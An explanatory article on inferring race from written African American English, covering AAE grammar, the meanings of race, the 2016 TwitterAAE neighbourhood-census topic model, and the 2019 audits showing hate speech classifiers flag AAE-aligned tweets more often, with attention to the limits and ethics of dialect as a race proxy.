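# Inferring Race from Written Dialect: Why It Is Contested and What Ethical Limits Apply

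## African American English, race and the step from one to the other

Inferring race from written dialect means using the English in a text to estimate whether its author is Black, or whether a collection of texts comes mainly from Black authors. The dialect is African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans speak and some write. Much of the research uses posts on Twitter (now X), where posts are public but few users state their race. People disagree about the practice because a researcher can use the estimate to check whether a moderation filter deletes Black users' posts too often, but someone else can use it to sort users by race without asking them.

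### A variety with its own grammar

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, define African American English (AAE) as a variety spoken predominantly, though not exclusively, by African Americans. Dacon (2022), in *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis*, lists other names for it, including Black English, Ebonics, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and African American Language, and some current papers still use AAVE. The usual contrast is with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and offices teach and expect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) instead uses "White Mainstream English", to show that people treat white Americans' speech as the neutral standard.

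Outside linguistics, many people think AAE is careless English. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise the variety many of its African American students spoke and take it into account when teaching Standard English. A public argument followed. In January 1997 the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "slang" and "broken English" as incorrect and demeaning.

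AAE is rule-governed in the sense that its speakers accept some sentences and reject others, as the verb *be* shows. An uninflected *be* marks a habit. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings; to say what Sue is doing now, a speaker would use "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing". The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, the *Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures*, gives a sharper example. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is acceptable as a statement about where churches usually put them, but not about one particular pool, because that pool's location is fixed rather than recurring.

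Completive *done* marks an event as already finished, so "Sue done sung that song" means she has already sung it. This *done* goes only before a verb. When combined with habitual *be*, it always comes second, as in "Sue be done sung", which means Sue has usually already sung.

Both features appear in writing. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, quote tweets such as "I be tripping bruh" and "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak". They also collected spellings that follow pronunciation, such as *dey* for "they", *iont* for "I don't" and *talmbout* for "talking about". Other spellings they found, such as *dwn* for "down", seem to be habits of particular online communities, unrelated to pronunciation. A program that learns from tweets will pick up both kinds of spelling.

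### Who uses it, and with whom

According to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Social Dialects*, most speakers of African American English (AAE) are Black for historical reasons, but social factors mean that not all Black people speak it. APiCS associates AAE with working-class African Americans and notes that some people grow up speaking it natively, while others use it only in certain close networks. AAE also varies by region. Speakers in south-west Louisiana, for example, may share patterns with Louisiana Creole that speakers elsewhere lack.

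People who are not African American also use features of African American English. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that some queer communities have adopted some of them. Habitual *be* also occurs in Caribbean and Irish English, whose speakers may not have borrowed it from the United States.

The same person may also write AAE to a cousin and SAE to a manager. Linguists call this code-switching, and it can take effort. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of how people experience speech recognition software, African American and Native American participants were the most aware of this burden. Speakers may shift towards standard forms with a stranger or an interviewer who is not African American, so when De Timmerman and colleagues drew conversations from a public archive of interviews with AAE speakers, they kept only the 48 interviews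 in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well. They then searched 100 random segments of five turns each for five grammatical features, including habitual *be*. Even then, 37 of the segments contained none of the five. A longer list of features would have caught more, but a tweet would probably show fewer features than these segments did, because it is usually much shorter than five turns of talk and strangers can read it.

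### Three things that "race" can mean

Social scientists widely call race a social construct. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (natural language processing), Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) explain that the categories came from history, political power and colonial conquest rather than biology. They can still have large effects on people's lives.

The US census is good evidence for this view. *Counting Race* (Tian, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) lists the categories of the first census, in 1790: free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. Census takers once decided which race to record. *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025), from the pollsters' association AAPOR, describes how people came to identify their own race when households began to fill in most forms themselves, and how they could choose several races from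 2000. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. According to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026), the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of that rise to better question design, coding and processing. Changes of this kind would not make a biological trait more common.

In work on dialect, "race" can refer to several different facts, and writers need to be clear about which one they mean. Self-reported race is what a person answers when asked. Perceived race is what other people take the person to be, and the two can differ. Field and colleagues add reflected race, the race you believe others see in you. Census race now rests on self-reports. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Topic of Race* states that the Bureau does not tell people which boxes to mark, and that its categories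 reflect a social definition. However, dialect researchers usually use census race as a percentage for an area, such as the share of residents who are Black. That percentage describes a neighbourhood and does not establish the race of a particular author who tweets from there.

The collection of these figures is in dispute. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which has covered the topic since 1790, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026). The bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey, an ongoing sample survey, and take the rest of the data from government records. Contreras reports that civil rights advocates object because this would give the government more say over a person's race and the person less. The survey will also keep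 its older categories for now. Talking Points Memo found in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026) that the bureau had shelved a 2024 revision for the 2027 edition. The revision would have added a Middle Eastern or North African category and merged the separate question on Hispanic origin into the question on race.

### What the software returns

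A dialect classifier is a program that scores how strongly a text resembles a given dialect. The best-known one for AAE is the TwitterAAE model, which Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from geolocated tweets and neighbourhood census data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used it to estimate the probabilities of AAE and white-aligned English for each tweet, and for one large collection assigned a dialect only where the probability exceeded 80%. A tweet that passes such a threshold is AAE-aligned, meaning that the model links its wording to Black neighbourhoods, whoever wrote it. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that the author has an 85% chance of being Black.

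Other programs count grammatical features. Dorn and colleagues score each tweet on about fifteen features, including habitual *be*, completive *done* and *ain't*, scale each score from 0 to 1, and call the average dialect density. They classify a tweet as high-density at 0.07 or above. This is roughly equivalent to one feature at full strength, which contributes about 0.067 to the average.

A proxy is something a researcher measures in place of something they cannot, as when an economist uses a person's postcode in place of their income. A dialect proxy is a dialect score used in place of an author's unknown race. Dorn and colleagues use their score only as a proxy for whether somebody speaks AAVE, while Sap and colleagues use AAE as a proxy for race.

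The purpose is often to audit another classifier, such as a filter that flags hate speech. The filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If it flags 20 of 100 harmless AAE-aligned tweets and 10 of 100 harmless white-aligned ones, the rates are 20% and 10%, so users who write AAE-aligned tweets have their harmless posts flagged twice as often. Somebody has to decide which texts are harmless, and that decision can change the rates a lot. Dorn and colleagues faced the same problem in auditing programs that detect emotion, because they needed to establish which emotions a tweet expressed. For high-scoring tweets, they left the decision to African American annotators fluent in AAVE.

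### The argument for the proxy

Sap and colleagues compress the case for a dialect proxy into a few sentences. Spelled out, with support from other work, it runs like this:

1. Platforms do not record race. Twitter accounts typically carry no self-reported race, and Blodgett and colleagues add that many of the names on them are obviously not real, which makes guessing from names unreliable.
2. Nobody can measure unequal treatment without some grouping. Field and colleagues hold that one cannot assess the harms of a language system without comparing how it performs on text by, and directed to, people of different races.
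3. Use of AAE correlates with being Black. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) goes further and argues that one cannot separate the variety from its speakers, who are primarily Black people in the United States.
4. So a dialect score can stand in for race where race is missing.

Step 1 describes the data that platforms supply, but researchers can also ask people their race. Sap and colleagues used a second collection, with tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their race, but only 374 were African American. Researchers use dialect as a proxy for race mostly because asking is slow and yields small samples.

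Step 2 seems right, but it leaves open which grouping to use. If a filter deletes harmless AAE, it wrongs people who write AAE, whatever their race. A researcher can show this by comparing dialects, without a proxy for race. Race becomes relevant only when the researcher wants to conclude that the filter harms Black people.

Most of the problems are in step 3, because a real correlation can support much less than it appears to. Suppose a platform has 1,000 authors, 150 of them Black, and each posts one tweet. If 40% of the Black authors and 3% of the others write a tweet that scores as AAE, the high-scoring tweets include 60 by Black authors and about 26 by others. Roughly 70% of the high-scoring tweets then have a Black author, but the score misses 90 of the 150 Black authors. On a forum with only 20 Black members in 1,000, the same classifier and the same writing habits would produce about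 8 high-scoring tweets from Black authors and 29 from others, so the share with a Black author would fall to about 22%.

Blodgett and colleagues wrote that one could read an author's neighbourhood figures as the probability of the author's race only "under strong assumptions". They preferred to call the figures a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood. Field and colleagues stress that the resulting collection of tweets is explicitly not intended for inferring race.

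### Three inferences from one score

Step 4 is also vague, because "stand in for race" can allow three different inferences. The individual inference is that this author is Black, and checking it requires the author's own report. The group inference is that these texts come mostly from Black authors, and reports from a sample of the same population are enough to check it. The treatment inference is that readers or systems will treat this author as Black. This inference depends on perceived race, which Field and colleagues say is often appropriate for studying discrimination, and researchers can test it by observing how readers or systems react.

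The invented tweet "dey be late every week n I done stopped waiting" contains a spelling that follows pronunciation (*dey*), habitual *be* and completive *done*, so any reasonable classifier should give it a high score for African American English.

Suppose first that the author is a white man who grew up among Black neighbours, writes as his friends do, and posts on the platform with 150 Black authors. The individual inference is false, but the group inference still holds because about 70% of tweets with scores like his have Black authors. The treatment inference may also hold if a moderator who sees only the words imagines a Black author and judges the tweet on that basis.

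If one of the small forum's 20 Black members wrote the same words, the individual inference would now be true, but the group inference would be false because most of the high-scoring tweets there come from people who are not Black. A researcher who reported the average treatment of those tweets as the treatment of Black members would mostly be describing how people who are not Black were treated.

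The author could also be a Black woman on the larger platform whose profile picture shows a white actor. The individual and group inferences would both hold, but a reader who relies on the picture may take her for a white person imitating African American English, in which case the treatment inference fails. The treatment inference has to be restated for software, because a filter that processes only text doesn't have to assign anyone a race. For such a filter, "treated as Black" can mean only that it handles her tweet as it handles other texts with the same features.

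If she had written "They are late every week, so I have stopped waiting", the score would be low. A low score is weak evidence about race, since 90 of the 150 Black authors in the invented example have one. Readers might still treat her as Black if her own photograph were on the account. *Rejected Dialects* cites work on listeners who hear racialised speech in discriminatory ways even when the speaker follows the accepted norms. An audit that identifies Black authors by their dialect would miss that discrimination because it would not count her among them.

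## The 2016 model that labels tweets from neighbourhood census data

A program can learn to recognise AAE only from examples of it, and Twitter did not label tweets by dialect. Blodgett and colleagues in 2016 used tweets' locations instead. Many phones attached coordinates to tweets, and the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of small areas. Because AAE has close ties to particular Black communities, words that appeared mostly in tweets from Black neighbourhoods could serve as a rough guide to it. Machine learning researchers call this distant supervision, which means training a model on a loosely related signal instead of on labels that people assigned to each text.

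### What keyword searches missed

Earlier studies of AAE on Twitter mostly searched for spellings that linguists already knew. *Big Data and Black Twitter* (Jones, 2014) previewed a project to map regions within AAE from tweets. The conference abstract in Zwicky's *Variation in AAVE* (2015) describes more than thirty nonstandard spellings, such as *sholl* for "sure". The article that followed in 2015 showed that the geographic distribution of these spellings matches African Americans' migration routes out of the South. Language Jones' *A different look at AAE dialect regions* (2018) reports a similar south-to-north pattern for *sholl* in a separate set of a million tweets from 2013.

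In *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) collected 79,396 tweets that contained either spelling from one of 25 pairs, such as *skreet* and "street". They linked each tweet to the nearest of 110 large cities and compared its spelling with the city's demographics. The best predictors, which included the share of Black residents, explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation. This is unsurprising because a city of 200,000 people or more usually has both Black and white neighbourhoods, and a citywide percentage hides the difference between them.

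A keyword search also misses people who write AAE but use none of the 25 spellings. It picks up people who are quoting or discussing the dialect, and Jørgensen and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 20 uses of *bafroom* were of this kind. Jørgensen and colleagues also kept only tweets that langid.py, a program that guesses a text's language, classed as English. Blodgett and colleagues later found that langid.py rejects AAE-aligned tweets more often than white-aligned ones, so the filter probably removed some of the tweets that the search was meant to collect.

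### From coordinates to a neighbourhood average

Blodgett and colleagues started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013. Only 90 million, or about 0.6%, had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or with three or more hashtags, and tweets by people with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

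For each tweet they looked up four percentages for its block group in the 2013 American Community Survey: non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these over all of a user's tweets. If user $u$ sent $n_u$ tweets, and $c_m$ is the list of four percentages for tweet $m$, the user's average is

$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_m c_m$$

Suppose a user sends two tweets from their home neighbourhood, where residents are 80% Black, 10% white, 8% Hispanic and 2% Asian, and one from their work neighbourhood, where residents are 20% Black, 70% white, 5% Hispanic and 5% Asian. The average across the three tweets is 60% Black, 30% white, 7% Hispanic and 3% Asian. A white user and a Black user who tweeted from the same places would get the same figures.

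Blodgett and colleagues first tried the simplest next step, which was to calculate the same kind of average for each word. Among words that occurred at least 3,000 times, they took the 100 with the highest average Black share. They then collected every user who had at least ten tweets and used one of these words in at least 20% of their tweets. This produced 41,774 users and 2.3 million tweets. However, the cut-offs were arbitrary, and the method missed people who write AAE only occasionally and could not distinguish between tweets by the same user.

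### One word distribution for each group

The final model is a kind of topic model. In a topic model, each "topic" is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and a text is a mixture of topics. Topics normally emerge from the text alone. Here Blodgett and colleagues tied four topics to the four census groups, so that each would become a word distribution for one group. The vocabulary has 191,873 words, and the model treats each tweet as if its author had written it in three steps:

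1. For tweet $m$, draw a mixture of the four topics, $\theta_m \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\pi_u)$. On average this mixture equals the author's neighbourhood figures, but any one tweet can differ from them.
2. For each word position $t$, draw a topic $z_t$ from that mixture.
3. Draw the word itself from the word distribution of that topic, $\phi_{z_t}$.

Because every tweet has its own mixture, the same person can write AAE in one tweet and standard English in the next.

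Nobody writes tweets this way, of course. The steps are useful because a program can run them backwards, starting from the words and the neighbourhood averages and working out which topic each word probably came from. It begins with provisional assignments and then goes through the collection word by word, choosing a new topic each time. The probability of assigning word $w$ in tweet $m$ to topic $k$ is proportional to

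$$\frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

The first fraction is roughly how common the word is in topic $k$ so far. $N_{wk}$ is the number of times the program has assigned this word to the topic, and $N_k$ is the number of all words in the topic. The constant $\beta$, spread over the $V$ words of the vocabulary, keeps the fraction above zero. In the second fraction, $N_m$ is the number of other words in the tweet, $N_{mk}$ is how many of those currently belong to topic $k$, and $\pi_{uk}$ is group $k$'s share in the author's neighbourhood average. Blodgett and colleagues ran 300 passes over 586 million words and averaged the counts from the last 50.

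If the invented user with the 60% Black average tweets "iont know wea she at" ("I don't know where she is"), the program might reach *wea* with three of the other four words assigned to the African American topic and one to the white topic. With $\alpha = 10$, the second fraction is then (3 + 6)/(4 + 10), or about 0.64, for the African American topic and (1 + 3)/(4 + 10), or about 0.29, for the white one. If *wea* makes up 87 of every million words in the African American topic and 0.1 of every million in each of the others, the first fraction is so much larger for the African American topic that the probability of *wea* belonging to it is above 99.9%. It would still be above 99% if the user's average were only 10% Black.

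If an ordinary word such as "know" is equally common in all four topics, only the second fraction matters. With the same counts for the other words, "know" goes to the African American topic with a probability of 64% for this user, but only 29% for a user whose average is 10% Black. A neutral word's topic therefore depends largely on the user's neighbourhood, which a distinctive word can override. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) point out in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that a tweet in the released data can have a high African American share because of its wording or because of where its author tweeted from. A tweet that says only "good morning" could have a high share if it came from an almost entirely Black area.

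### What alpha does, and why it is 10

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much a tweet's mixture can differ from the author's neighbourhood average. For a user whose neighbourhood average is 60% Black, the standard deviation of the African American share across tweets is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/(\alpha + 1)}$ before the program takes any words into account. That is about 35 percentage points when $\alpha$ is 1, 15 points when it is 10, and 5 points when it is 100. If $\alpha$ were infinite, every tweet's mixture would equal the neighbourhood average.

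In the formula above, setting $\alpha$ to 10 is like adding ten imaginary words to every tweet and dividing them among the topics according to the census. Tweets in the samples Blodgett and colleagues measured averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood has slightly more weight in the second fraction than the rest of the tweet.

They had no independent way to find the right value of $\alpha$, because that would require knowing how closely AAE use follows race, which they describe as complicated and imperfect even for individual authors. They settled on 10, which produced a correlation of about 0.8 between the share of a user's words in the African American topic and the Black share in the user's neighbourhood average. Raising $\alpha$ raises this correlation, so the 0.8 mostly reflects how much they chose to trust the census. It doesn't measure how accurately the model detects AAE, let alone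 Black authors.

The number of topics was also chosen by trial and error. An early version had only two, African American and everything else, and Spanish words ended up in the African American topic. With four topics, they moved to the Asian topic instead of the Hispanic one, along with words from other languages. The Asian topic's correlation with the census figures was only 0.29, against 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three, so it seems to have partly become a catch-all for words that didn't fit elsewhere.

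### Scoring a new tweet

The released program works on tweets from anywhere because it does not use location. It gives each of the four topics the same small starting weight, equivalent to 1/16 of a word, and then calculates the score from the words in the tweet. The census data therefore affects a new score only through the word distributions it helped shape.

According to the notes to the code, slanglab's *twitteraae*, the scores estimate the share of words that come from each demographically associated variety, and only the African American and white scores are reliable. In the notes' two examples, "Hello there" scores 17% African American, 27% Hispanic, 23% Asian and 33% white, which provides almost no information, while "Af af af" scores 84% African American. *Af* is an online abbreviation of "as fuck", so a tweet can get a very high African American score without any of the grammar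 or pronunciation that linguists describe as AAE.

### Checking the output against known features of AAE

To test the model, Blodgett and colleagues built two collections. The AAE-aligned corpus contains 830,000 tweets from users for whom at least 80% of words belonged to the African American topic. The white-aligned corpus contains 7.3 million tweets from users who met the same threshold for the white topic. For both, the Hispanic and Asian topics together had to account for less than 5%. They selected users, not individual tweets, so a tweet in the AAE-aligned corpus may contain no AAE. The two corpora together hold about 14% of the 59.2 million tweets, and comparisons between them leave out users who met neither set of criteria.

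Checking so many tweets by hand was impractical. Blodgett (2021), in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, adds that there may be no principled way to decide where AAE, or any other variety, begins and ends. The 2016 tests instead checked whether AAE features that linguists had already documented were more common in the tweets the model associated with AAE.

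For spelling, they divided a word's probability in the African American topic by its probability in the other topics:

$$r_{AA}(w) = \frac{p(w \mid \text{African American topic})}{p(w \mid \text{other topics})}$$

The 2016 paper tested 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, taken from the two keyword studies of 2015. The ratio was at least 1 for every spelling except *brotha*, which seems to have passed into general use. It was at least 100 for 13 of them, and *sholl* had the highest, at about 1,802. A ratio of 1 is easy to reach, and the earlier studies had already linked spellings like these to places with more Black residents, so a model trained on neighbourhood data was likely to find them again. The 13 ratios of at least 100 are better evidence.

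The grammatical test is more demanding because the model ignores word order and cannot recognise a construction. Blodgett and colleagues sorted tweets into ten bands by their African American score, sampled 200,000 from each band, and searched for three AAE constructions: habitual *be*, completive *done*, and *gone* as a future marker, as in "Then she gon be single". All three became more common as the score rose to the 0.7 to 0.8 band, then declined in the higher bands. The researchers suggest the decline may be due to the highest-scoring tweets being shorter, averaging 7.1 words in the top band.

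These tests support the claim that high-scoring tweets contain more AAE. Neither test used data on any individual author's race, so they cannot show how well the score predicts race. Later researchers checked this against self-reported race.

### What one habitual *be* tells you

Habitual *be* was 11.94 times as frequent in the AAE-aligned corpus as in the white-aligned one. But the white-aligned corpus is nearly nine times as large, so a tweet containing habitual *be* is only somewhat more likely to come from the AAE-aligned corpus.

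About 10% of the tweets in the two corpora combined are AAE-aligned. Habitual *be* is strong evidence that a tweet is one of them, but it raises the probability only to about 58%. If habitual *be* appeared in 1 in every 10,000 white-aligned tweets, it would appear in 11.94 in every 10,000 AAE-aligned tweets. The white-aligned corpus would then have 730 such tweets and the AAE-aligned corpus about 991, which is about 58% of the 1,721 total. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but it cancels out, so any other rate would give the same percentage.

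This calculation treats 11.94 as a ratio of rates, which is more plausible than a ratio of raw counts. Blodgett and colleagues call it a ratio of "occurrences" and don't say whether they adjusted for the size of the corpora. If it were a ratio of raw counts, the answer would be 92%, and the construction would be about 105 times as frequent per tweet in the AAE-aligned corpus. That is hard to believe, because their search pattern, a pronoun followed by *be* and a verb, also matches standard questions such as "will you be going", which should be fairly common in white-aligned tweets.

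The same false matches probably make 11.94 an underestimate for genuine habitual *be*. In a later hand-checked sample, Blodgett found ten examples in 250 AAE-aligned tweets and none in 250 white-aligned ones. These counts are too small for a reliable ratio, but a stricter search might well raise the 58%. The construction is also rare. Blodgett's later search of all 59.2 million tweets returned 209,866 matches, and about 85% of a sample were genuine, which implies roughly 3 in every 1,000 tweets. A person would usually have to write many tweets before anyone could infer their race from this feature.

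### What the model was for

Blodgett and colleagues tested whether ordinary language software works worse on AAE. They began with language identification, because anyone analysing American opinion on Twitter is likely to discard non-English tweets first. Langid.py classed 13.2% of AAE-aligned tweets as not English, against 7.6% of white-aligned ones. For Twitter's own identifier, the figures were 8.4% and 5.9%. Nearly all of these tweets were English. In a sample of 300, only 3 were clearly in another language.

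They also tested two parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical relations in a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. An annotator who could not see the model's scores marked the relations around the main verb in 100 tweets from each corpus. Google's SyntaxNet recovered 64.0% of these relations in AAE-aligned tweets and 80.4% in white-aligned tweets. Stanford's CoreNLP recovered 50.0% and 71.0%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain with only 100 tweets from each corpus, but the standard error for SyntaxNet's 16-point gap was about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

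Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) followed up with 500 annotated tweets, half of them AAE, in *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*. In a later account of these experiments, Blodgett reports that the gap was 14.0 points with a parser trained on standard text. It fell to 5.9 points when the researchers replaced the component that labels nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with one designed for Twitter, and almost all of the change came from better results on AAE-aligned tweets. Much of the original gap therefore came from errors in labelling the words, a step that comes before the parser analyses the grammar.

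Tweet length could also have distorted the language identification results, since short tweets are harder to identify and AAE-aligned tweets tend to be short. Blodgett and O'Connor tested this in 2017 by comparing AAE-aligned and white-aligned tweets of similar length, using 20,000 tweets. The table shows the percentage that each program correctly classed as English, for the shortest and longest tweets.

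| Program | AAE-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AAE-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

The gap persisted, though it varied a great deal between programs, and Twitter's identifier did better on long AAE-aligned tweets than on long white-aligned ones. The short tweets matter most in practice because 41.7% of AAE-aligned tweets have five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculated that an analyst who kept only the tweets that Twitter classed as English would keep 54.0% of the shortest AAE-aligned tweets and 73.7% of the shortest white-aligned ones. Among these tweets, AAE-aligned opinions would appear 27% less often than they should, relative to white-aligned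 ones.

They describe this as an undercount of African American speakers. But they measured AAE-aligned tweets, and a conclusion about Black speakers requires the group inference, which may well hold but which the paper does not test. They are more careful in a footnote than in the main text, hesitating even to call the two collections "AAE" and "SAE" because, strictly speaking, they have only word distributions that correlate with demographics.

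The 2016 paper also used the model to correct langid.py's misclassification of AAE tweets as non-English. If langid.py rejects a tweet but the model assigns at least 90% of it to the African American, Hispanic and white topics combined, a rule overrides the rejection and classes the tweet as English. On tweets from 2014 that the model had not seen, this raised the share of high-scoring AAE tweets classed as English from 80.1% to 99.5%. The correction requires no assumption about who wrote a tweet. Researchers who later audited hate speech classifiers with the same model did need such an assumption, because they wanted to draw conclusions about Black users.

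### A rough proxy from 2013

Blodgett and colleagues acknowledged that the census average is only a rough proxy. One reason is that the coordinates record where people were when they tweeted, which may be work, school or a bus rather than home. Another is that the people who tweet from an area may not resemble its residents, a problem that Jørgensen and colleagues had already raised about income. A few white students who tweet constantly from a mostly Black neighbourhood would all get that neighbourhood's average.

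The model also uses a single African American word distribution for the whole country. Jones had shown that AAE spellings differ by region, and Masis, Eggleston and colleagues call the uniformity of AAE a myth that early research helped to spread, in *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter*. The model may therefore favour forms used in places where many people had location switched on, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

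Users who share their location are an unusual group. Blodgett and colleagues acknowledged this and thought it reasonable to compare users of different races within the group, but they offered no test of that assumption. Eggleston, Masis and O'Connor's *Tw4Yr Filters* describes a larger collection from the same laboratory, with about 227 million located tweets, which stops in April 2015. The 2016 model's vocabulary comes entirely from 2013, so it lacks slang that Black users have coined since then. If a word has since spread to everyone else, as *brotha* already had, it still raises the score of anyone who uses it.

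## The 2019 audits of hate speech classifiers

In 2019 two research teams used the TwitterAAE model to check whether hate speech classifiers penalise Black users. Sap and colleagues had seen signs of this when they tried a few phrases on Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, scored 95%. To show that classifiers penalise Black users, and not just certain phrases, both teams needed a proxy for race, and their audits are the strongest case for using dialect as that proxy.

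### Labels that follow the dialect

Hate speech classifiers learn from tweets that people have labelled, so Sap and colleagues began with the labels in two widely used datasets from 2017 and 2018. The 2017 dataset contains 24,783 tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. Crowdworkers labelled these tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. For the 2018 dataset, crowdworkers labelled about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none.

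The AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the 2017 dataset and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the 2018 dataset, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations with the most serious labels were weaker. For "hate speech" in the 2017 dataset, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.06). For "hateful" in the 2018 dataset, it was 0.14, but fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets with the n-word in its -a spelling, which many Black speakers use as a friendly or neutral term. Almost all the other correlations held up whichever single word the researchers left out.

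They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. With the 2017 dataset, the false positive rate for "offensive" was 46.3% for AAE-aligned tweets and 9.0% for white-aligned ones. With the 2018 dataset, the rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Mistakes in the other direction favoured white-aligned tweets, as the 2018 classifier assigned "none" to 30.5% of those that had another label, compared with 4.2% of the AAE-aligned ones.

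The 46.3% false positive rate for "offensive" probably doesn't mean that the classifier flagged nearly half of harmless AAE tweets. The classifier chooses among three labels, so a false positive can be any tweet that it calls offensive and annotators called something else, including hate speech. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used the same split of the data and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic, which left 49 harmless ones. No whole number of tweets out of 49 gives 46.3%, but 75 out of 162 does, and the two comparable rates in the paper equal 62 and 69 out of 162. So the denominator was probably 162 tweets, of which about 113 had the hate speech label. If the classifier calls one of those offensive, it counts as a false positive even though "offensive" is the milder label. The paper nevertheless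 cites the 46.3% as a false positive rate for hate speech and abusive language.

The rates from the 2018 dataset are ambiguous in the same way, but less so, because annotators had labelled only 71% of its AAE test tweets as toxic. Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected without selecting for offensive words. The average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE-aligned tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones, and the average probability of "abusive" was 24.6% and 11.4%. A ratio of about 2 to 1 is a better summary of the audit than 46.3% against 9.0%. The ratio fell to about 1.5 to 1 when they grouped tweets by users' self-reported race.

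### The same test on five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was limited to one or two sets of labels. They used five Twitter datasets. Crowdworkers had labelled two, researchers another two, and feminist and anti-racism activists the fifth. They trained the same simple classifier, which gives weights to words and short phrases, on each dataset.

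To choose tweets for the comparison, they averaged the TwitterAAE scores of each user's tweets. They kept users whose African American share averaged at least 80%, with the Hispanic and Asian shares together at 10% or less, and applied the same rule to the white share. This gave 1.1 million AAE-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and recorded the share of each sample that the classifier assigned to each label. This resampling, called bootstrapping, shows how much those shares vary by chance.

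Davidson and colleagues made 11 comparisons. AAE-aligned tweets received the negative label more often than white-aligned tweets in nine, and one showed no significant difference. In the remaining comparison, the classifier assigned the label "racism" to only 0.1% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets. The table shows the main labels, with each dataset named after its creators. The last two columns give the ratio when they repeated the test only on tweets that contained a particular word.

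| Dataset and label | AAE-aligned (%) | White-aligned (%) | Ratio | Ratio, tweets with the n-word (-a) | Ratio, tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy 2016, sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem 2016 (activists), sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson 2017, hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
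| Golbeck 2017, harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta 2018, hate speech | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta 2018, abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Most of the gaps shrink in the repeat test, and a few reverse, but this does not show that the classifiers are mostly fair once word choice is taken out. The one trained on the 2017 dataset flagged over 99% of tweets with the n-word as either hate speech or offensive in both groups, which left almost no room for a gap. The word appears in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, so a classifier that flags it every time still flags AAE-aligned users for it 15 times as often.

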